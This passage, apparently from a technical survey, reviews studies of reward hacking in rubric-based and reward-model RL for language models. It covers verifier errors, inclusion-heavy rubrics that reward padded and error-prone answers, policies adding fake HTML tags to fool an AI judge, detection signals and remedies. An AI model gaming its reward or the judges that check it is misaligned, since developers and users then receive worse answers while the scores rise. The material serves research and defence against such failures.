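This result may reflect the choice of reference judge more than the effect of reasoning. The reference judge answers directly and belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the direct judges, so they may share its preferences. Raychev and colleagues checked 80 pairs of stories with a different Qwen judge, which preferred the direct judges' policies in only 42. In one of the settings where the direct judge won, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak opened with the same line. A human reader would probably have objected, but the reference reward didn't reflect the repetition.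 The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Two ways to hack a rubric

A policy can exploit two weaknesses in rubric-based rewards. The verifier may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet. The rubric may also leave out something important, so that a worse response earns a higher score even when the verifier applies every criterion correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

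The Scale AI team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. The reward was the usual weighted share of rubric criteria met. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. The team compared both verifiers with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained policy's responses, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong one agreed on 92% of both.

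The panel graded the same responses with the same rubrics and the same formula, so any gap between its reward and the training reward comes from the verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this gap with an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier, and checked how many of those the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

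If the verifier newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three judges reject only the one with weight 5, the rate is 50%. The measure is deliberately conservative because a criterion that even one judge accepts doesn't count as an error.

| Run | Exploitation rate at the start | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | 39% | rises to 65% |
| Science, weak verifier | 63% | rises to 75% |
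| Medicine, strong verifier | 15–21% | same range, no upward trend |
| Science, strong verifier | 19–28% | same range, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier in medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. The policy's score on HealthBench, whose criteria were not used in training, followed a similar pattern, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then losing about a fifth of that gain. With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

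The exploitation rate can be high even if the policy is not exploiting anything, because a verdict that has just changed from fail to pass is more likely to be wrong than an average verdict. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria, yet 39% of the first new credits were wrong. Because the rate is a share of new credits, it can also rise when genuine improvements run out. The falling panel and HealthBench scores are stronger evidence that the policy got worse.

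The strong verifier's 15% to 21% may include mistakes by the panel. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models' verdicts with those of medical experts on other responses, the strong verifier reached a macro-F1 of 80.2 and the panel members reached 79.7 to 80.9, so there is little reason to assume that the panel is right when it disagrees with the strong verifier. The weak verifier scored 76.3, so its disagreements with the panel are easier to attribute to its own mistakes.

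### How verifiers get it wrong

GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of the 53,447 wrong credits across the four runs, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. They fell into three groups of similar size:

- Partial answers to compound criteria (36.0%). The criterion asks for two things and the response supplies one, or it asks for three examples and gets two. A response that recommends a drug might earn full credit on a criterion that also asks for the dose.
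- Implied content treated as stated (34.6%). The verifier infers a claim that the response never makes, or accepts a recommendation without the reason that the criterion requires.
- Imprecise matching (29.4%). The verifier accepts a related concept in place of the right one, or credits a response for being on the right topic.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have found more opportunities to exploit the same types of error, without discovering new ones.

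These mistakes, like the mathematics judge's errors, are about single yes-or-no questions, so the Proxy Compression Hypothesis in Wang and colleagues' survey doesn't explain them well. Splitting a judgement into criteria at least makes such mistakes easier to find.

### When the rubric leaves things out

To test the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier with the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The same three panel models judged each pair with the rubric and again without it. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

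The judges working without a rubric also graded each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, probably because of what the rubrics reward. A language model sorted their 12,956 criteria by type, and 90.2% of the weight goes to things a response should include. Almost half of the total weight is for stating a specific fact, and most of the rest is for lists of items, matters of style and safety disclaimers. Only 8.6% is for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew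 from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

With such weights, adding material raises the reward even when some of it is wrong. Longer answers contained more false claims, mostly because they contained more claims of every kind. As the policy met more inclusion criteria on a given prompt, it tended to make more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed.

That matters for reading the table because the judges' scale for factual correctness counts errors. An answer with one or two false claims gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3, however long it is. Under the judges' instructions, a response that lists many items and gets several wrong should also score below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original model's short answers. No people judged these pairs, and a user who wanted a thorough overview might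 be more forgiving.

The result is weaker on HealthBench's prompts, where the same trained policy's overall grade was only 0.24 points below the original's. Its answers also grew less there, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. But the policy had trained on the inclusion-heavy rubrics, so this doesn't show that more balanced ones would do less damage. In a comparison judged by GPT-5.4 alone, the strong verifier cut the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

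*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar drop in scores on medical criteria that its training rubrics left out. An 8-billion-parameter policy's score on these criteria fell from 62.5 to 29.5 after training on a weighted rubric. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model raised the score to 75.6, so further training doesn't inevitably lower it.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

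Running three of the best available models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that requires only the policy. Their self-internalization gap measures how differently the policy writes when it is given the rubric.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the policy found each response with the rubric in view and how probable it found the same response without it:

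gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

Suppose the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −1.0 with it, a gap of −0.3. If training teaches the policy to write without the rubric what it would write with it, the gap moves towards zero. Responses written with the rubric work as a target because they are good by the panel's standard. In the medical run with the weak verifier, they scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while responses written without it never scored above 0.38.

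The gap followed the panel's reward closely in all four runs, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak verifiers, it stopped closing at about the point where the panel's reward peaked. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not show when the panel's reward had peaked. In medical runs with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, stopping when the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the highest training reward. Both losses are small, so using the gap to decide when to stop mainly saves computation.

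The signal also can't detect an incomplete rubric, since it uses the rubric as the ideal. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, indicating by this measure that the policy was still improving. But when the panel judged without the rubric, it found that policy's answers worse than the original model's. The drift monitor in General Preference Reinforcement Learning has the same limitation, because it only compares the proxy's own dimensions with one another.

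### Repeating the pattern and testing the cause

Mahmoud and colleagues ran training once per setting, so some of the differences between runs could be luck. The medical exploitation rate rose by about 25 points with all three policy sizes, so that rise is unlikely to be luck. The 12-point rise in science lacks this supporting evidence.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same divergence with a newer 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy. GPT-4o-mini again supplied the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the reference score. On the hardest HealthBench prompts, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the reference score fell by about 22 points from its peak. As Yang and colleagues argue, a reference judge that was always too strict would lower scores throughout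 training, but it wouldn't make them peak and then fall. A judge that became less reliable as the policy's style changed could produce that decline, and comparing two model judges can't rule this out.

These studies also can't prove what causes the hacking, because verifiers and rubrics have many flaws at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known flaw to the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on the score from an ordinary rubric judge plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a fixed format, blessings, and praise for the response itself. They used the judge's score without the bonus as the reference.

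Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature was already correlated with good answers early in training, because reinforcing those answers also reinforced the feature. Praise for the response itself was correlated with worse answers at first, and hacking with it took more than 450 steps to start on both datasets. It also did the most damage. The policy trained on health prompts with a bonus for such praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for one trained without the bonus and 42.8 before training. Since the two training runs differed only in the bonus, this is good evidence that a judge's bias can cause hacking, though real biases are less regular than a fixed bonus.

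The known starting points also let the team test ways of detecting hacking from training logs alone. Their best detector was an AI agent that compares early and late responses, guesses which shortcut the model learned, and searches for where it began. Its estimate of the starting point was off by 20 steps on average and 82 in the worst case. Simpler monitors that looked at one step at a time failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs. Because all six runs contained hacking, the test couldn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

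The evidence on causes is still correlational for incomplete rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights or adding criteria for things to avoid, then retraining. If answers stay long and error-prone even when avoidance criteria carry half the weight, the 90.2% figure is not the main explanation.

None of these rubric studies trained a scalar reward model alongside the rubric, so they can't show which of the two a policy hacks sooner. Comparing existing curves doesn't answer the question either, because Gao and colleagues used different policies, prompts and reference rewards. A direct test would apply the previous section's procedure to policies saved throughout training. People would need to judge these policies without seeing the rubric, because reference judgments based on it would miss whatever it leaves out.

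## Reducing reward hacking

Developers can repair the reward proxy before training, change how the policy learns from it, or stop training before the policy gets much worse. If the proxy is a rubric, the simplest precaution is to test several verifiers first. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested verifiers on 1,000 medical prompts, the small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B agreed with their reference panel on 90.4% of criteria, more often than GPT-4o-mini, the weak verifier in their training runs. Another open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, agreed on only 61.9%. It wrongly credited 37.1% of all criteria, so a policy trained against it could earn a lot of reward for criteria it hadn't met.

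### Which mistakes matter most

A proxy's mistakes about the best responses do the most damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show why in *Chasing the Tail*. Suppose the true rewards of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy's scores have the same spread but may be in the wrong order. The ideal policy under a KL penalty gives a response with proxy score u a weight of

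exp(u/β) / (β × (exp(1/β) − 1))

With β = 0.1, 63% of the trained policy's responses come from the top tenth by proxy score, and less than 1% come from the bottom half. Mistakes in the two halves therefore have very different effects:

| Proxy | Average true reward after training |
|---|---|
| Ranks every response correctly | 0.90 |
| Reverses the order of the worst half | 0.90 |
| Reverses the order of the best half | 0.60 |

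The KL divergence is 1.3 in all three cases, so it can't be used to detect the third. The theory assumes that equally good responses always get the same proxy score. Real proxies violate this assumption when they score the padded version of an answer higher, so the theory shows where mistakes are harmful but not how a policy finds them.

The starting policy rarely writes excellent responses, so Zhang and colleagues used responses from stronger models to improve rubrics. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. The method then scores a pool of the stronger models' responses with that rubric, and GPT-4.1 revises the rubric to distinguish the top two. The method repeats these steps with the revised rubric.

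In one example, two answers correctly diagnose a blood clot behind the eye, and both score 18 out of 20. Among other changes, the revised rubric adds a criterion for saying that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, and the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27. But the higher-scoring answer would tie with the other again without the three points it gets for linking the patient's eye pain to a sinus or tear-duct infection. That link doesn't appear in the answer as printed, which may be abridged.

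Zhang and colleagues trained an 8B Qwen policy on 5,000 medical prompts, using rubrics from different stages of this process. GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Source of the reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Rubric revised with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 29.1% |
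| Rubric revised with one pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Rubric revised with four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Rubric revised with four pairs from 16 models | 34.4% | 35.1% |
| Scalar reward model | 30.7% | 30.3% |

In longer runs, policies trained on the simpler rubrics peaked early and declined quickly. The rubrics revised using varied strong responses delayed the decline until late in training but didn't prevent it.

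The scalar model in the last row was trained on 10,000 pairs, half written by the policy's starting model and half by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training it only on Gemini's pairs lowered the win rate to 22.4%, perhaps because it learned superficial features of Gemini's style. However, the comparison favours the rubrics, which used up to 20,000 comparisons (four revisions for each of 5,000 prompts). The scalar model was also built on Llama, while the policy was a Qwen model, and Malik and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch can hurt PPO training badly.

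### Correcting a scalar reward model

The older remedy for a faulty reward model was to train several and average their scores. In *Helping or Herding?* (2024), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues concluded that such ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Averaging reduces only the errors the models make independently. Suppose five reward models all overrate padded answers by 1.0, and each also makes an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.0. Averaging their scores cuts that standard deviation to 0.45, but the average still overrates padded answers by 1.0. An ensemble also requires training and running extra models, yet an ensemble of three did not clearly beat the joint Bradley–Terry and multi-objective model.

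In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) introduce REFORM, which searches for a reward model's mistakes by generating good responses that the model scores too low and bad ones that it scores too high. To generate the good responses, REFORM uses a policy trained on the preference data. At each step, the policy proposes its five most likely next tokens, and REFORM picks the one that gives the text so far the lowest score, with an adjustment to keep the writing fluent. To generate the bad responses, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the score.

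REFORM does this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, because earlier work suggested that these influence training most. It keeps a new good response only if the reward model scores it below the original rejected one, and a new bad response only if the model scores it above the original chosen one. It then adds the correctly labeled pairs to the training data and retrains the reward model from scratch.

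In one case, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. A rejected answer suggesting dirt or cat litter scores 0.73, while a rambling, misspelled refusal scores −3.56. REFORM labels the refusal as better because it is less harmful, but no person checked that label, and someone who wanted a harmless prank might disagree.

REFORM adds about 10% to the training data, while RRM, an earlier augmentation method, multiplies it by eight. Pathmanathan and Huang tested both by adding padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings to responses. REFORM's reward models lost less accuracy on average, though they did slightly worse with capitals. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, a loss of three and nine pairs out of 512. Fine-tuning the old reward model on only the new pairs gave a much lower accuracy of 51.5%,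 so the developer has to retrain the model in full.

REFORM needs only a single score. It could search for faults in a rubric in the same way, but running a verifier on five candidates for every token would take a great deal of compute. Gemini rated policies trained with the corrected reward model as slightly less harmful. However, the PPO run stopped early, so it doesn't show whether REFORM delays reward hacking in longer runs.

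### Attacking a rubric before training

Rubrics can also be tested with responses designed to exploit them. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker model writes an answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task, and names the defect. For example, if a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

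A verifier confirms that the answer passes every criterion in the rubric. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and serious. If it is, a repair model revises the rubric, and the verifier checks that the flawed answer no longer gets full marks. A reviewer then checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted revision.

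The team measured how often the rubrics picked the better response, averaged over nine test sets:

| How the model wrote the rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 70.1% |
| By describing possible defects, without writing an answer | 71.7% |
| By writing answers that pass the rubric, without deliberate defects | 72.8% |
| By refining it as in *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0% |
| By the full attack and repair process | 77.1% |

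The size of the gain depends on the model that writes the rubrics. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1. Longer rubrics don't explain the gain, since the number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark.

Training results showed a similar range. Training on 2,000 real user prompts raised a 3B Qwen policy's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics and 18.2% for rubrics written from the prompt alone. For the newer Qwen3-4B, the same three methods gave 42.4%, 41.9% and 41.7%, so the repairs made little difference. Yang and colleagues reported only the finished policies' scores, so their results don't show whether the policies would have exploited the original rubrics.

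Each rubric takes many model calls, but the developer makes them only once and can reuse the rubric throughout training. The more serious limitation is that the same model acts as attacker, quality judge and repairer. If it treats a wrong drug dose as correct, it won't recognise the defect and may even write the wrong dose into the rubric.

### Changing the criteria during training

A policy can learn to exploit a fixed rubric because the same criteria earn reward at every step. *Rubric Dropout*, by a different team (Yang and colleagues), ignores a random subset of the criteria at each step and scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. In an invented example, a user asks how to treat a child's fever, and the rubric has six equally weighted criteria: (1) uses headings, (2) ends with a summary, (3) uses plain language, (4) gives the right dose, (5) names the danger signs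 and (6) says when to see a doctor. The method drops three of these at each step.

| Response | Criteria met | Full rubric | Step keeping 1, 4 and 5 | Step keeping 2, 3 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| C | 3, 6 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

With the full rubric, GRPO reinforces A, which is tidy but leaves out the dose and the danger signs. With the first subset, it reinforces B. If each response were scored on its own subset, two identical copies of C could score 0.00 and 0.67, and GRPO would reinforce one over the other.

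Dropout mainly makes some rewards less steady. It doesn't correct the rubric, because A still earns the most on average over many steps. Suppose a response leads its group by four points, and each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped. Its average lead falls to two points whether the four points come from one criterion or from four. But the standard deviation of the lead is two points with one criterion and one point with four. The team suggests that this noise makes the model slower to learn tricks that satisfy a single criterion, but presents the idea as motivation, not an established explanation.

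The table shows scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference judge, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Benchmark and policy size | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

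Most of these figures come from a single run. Two runs of the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1, and the second was no better than training without dropout. The medical gains are no larger than the gap between those two runs. The 8B science gains of six to seven points are more convincing, but the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. In the 8B medical runs, peak scores were similar with and without dropout. Like the drift monitor in General Preference Reinforcement Learning, dropout mainly protects a developer who trains for too long.

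Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria measure the same thing, dropping each with a 50% chance removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the reported comparisons. The largest gain was again for the 4B medical policy, but comparing the earlier pair of runs instead gives a loss of 1.1 points. Neither method needs extra judge calls, because the verifier already grades every criterion.

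*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds missing criteria to the rubric during training, which dropout can't do. It compares the current policy's responses with reference responses. OpenAI's o3-mini uses eight comparisons to find differences that the rubric misses and turns them into new criteria. A 7B Qwen policy trained this way did better than policies trained on fixed human rubrics or on a judge's overall grade. The evaluation used none of the new criteria, so the gain didn't come simply from testing the policy on criteria added during training. But the fixed evaluation rubrics can also miss faults, including some that the new criteria were meant to catch.

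Updating criteria this way targets faults that the policy produces, whereas an attacker model may invent faults that no policy would produce. However, the rubric can change only after the policy has produced a fault and perhaps earned reward for it.

### Avoiding steep rewards

Gradient regularisation works with any proxy that outputs a single reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacking often involves narrow spikes in the proxy, where a small change in a response produces a large jump in reward. A response's true quality rarely changes so suddenly. They therefore penalise the squared size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the expected reward changes as training adjusts the policy's weights.

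The method calculates the gradient, nudges the weights in that direction and calculates the gradient again. Suppose the policy has a single weight and its gradient is 2.0. After a nudge of 0.1 × 2.0, the gradient is 2.6. The change divided by 0.1 is 6. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the penalty is 0.6 and the update becomes 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4. Training takes a smaller step where the reward is getting steeper.

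Ackermann and colleagues tested this on school mathematics, where a program could check the policy's true accuracy. Before training, accuracy was 3.0% for the 0.5B policy and 37.5% for the 1.5B policy.

| Training reward and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AI judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
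| AI judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With no penalty, the 0.5B policy exploited the AI judge by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The gradient penalty prevented most of the damage, but both policies did better with an accurate reward from a program than with the AI judge and the gradient penalty.

The gradient penalty also helped with scalar reward models. On general instructions, a 3B policy trained with it won 59.2% of comparisons, versus 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. For a 0.5B policy, the win rates were 18.5%, 16.9% and 12.8%. GPT-4.1-nano supplied the training preferences and judged the results.

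The gradient penalty adds little time. In one setup, it increased the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per step, while generating responses took 7.4 seconds. But the mathematical argument assumes continuous actions, and text is discrete. A proxy can also be wrong where its reward changes only gradually. For example, if a reward model adds a little for every extra paragraph, the penalty may do little to stop the policy from padding its responses. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could even favour regions where the proxy is wrong in this way.

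### When to stop

Stopping training at the right time can work as well as changing the reward. In the 8B medical run without dropout, the reference score peaked at 31.2, above the late averages of both dropout runs in the table. Finding the peak requires a separate reference judge. The reference judge here, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost 20 times as much per input token as the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, so it is affordable every 20 steps but not for every training response. The peak is also the highest of 30 noisy scores and will be partly luck, so the developer should confirm the result on new prompts.

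New human comparisons are a better check than any judge. The reference judge can narrow the choice to two or three saved policies, which people then compare with the starting policy.

A limit on KL divergence takes much less compute because it needs no judge. In the mathematics experiments, a KL penalty helped when the judge was easy to fool but held the 0.5B policy back when a program checked the answers. No single limit suits every proxy, so the developer still needs a reference reward to choose one. The developer can also change the policy that divergence is measured from during training. Ackermann and colleagues periodically reset this comparison point to the current policy, which raised a 1B Pythia policy's win rate on summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% but made almost no difference for a 1.5B Qwen policy.

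### Blind spots shared by the judges

None of these studies had people judge the trained policies. In the mathematics experiments, a program checked the answers, but most of the other results depend on AI judges, some of which are closely related to the proxy.

| Remedy | Works with a single score? | Who or what judged the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| REFORM | Yes | Gemini |
| Refining with strong responses | The theory applies, but the method needs a rubric | GPT-4.1, which also wrote the rubrics |
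| RubricArmor | No | GPT-4.1, after training with GPT-4.1-mini |
| Rubric dropout | No | Claude Sonnet 4.6, after training with GPT-4o-mini |
| Updating criteria during training | No | An AI grader with fixed rubrics |
| Gradient regularisation | Yes | A program for mathematics, GPT-4.1-nano for instructions |

If the training judge and the test judge miss the same fault, both scores can rise while the answers get worse. For example, if hacking puts an invented citation in 30% of a policy's answers and the test judge misses four out of five of them, it detects the fault in only 6% of answers. A remedy that replaced invented citations with a fault the judge never detects would appear to work. The exploitation rate has the same weakness because it relies on the reference panel. Mahmoud and colleagues used models from three companies to reduce this risk, but they acknowledge that all three may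 share mistakes with the training verifier.

Comparing AI judges won't reveal a fault that all of them miss, so people need to check some of the answers that every judge rates highly, as well as the ones the judges disagree on. If a fault that people can recognise appears in 5% of the highly rated answers, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example.
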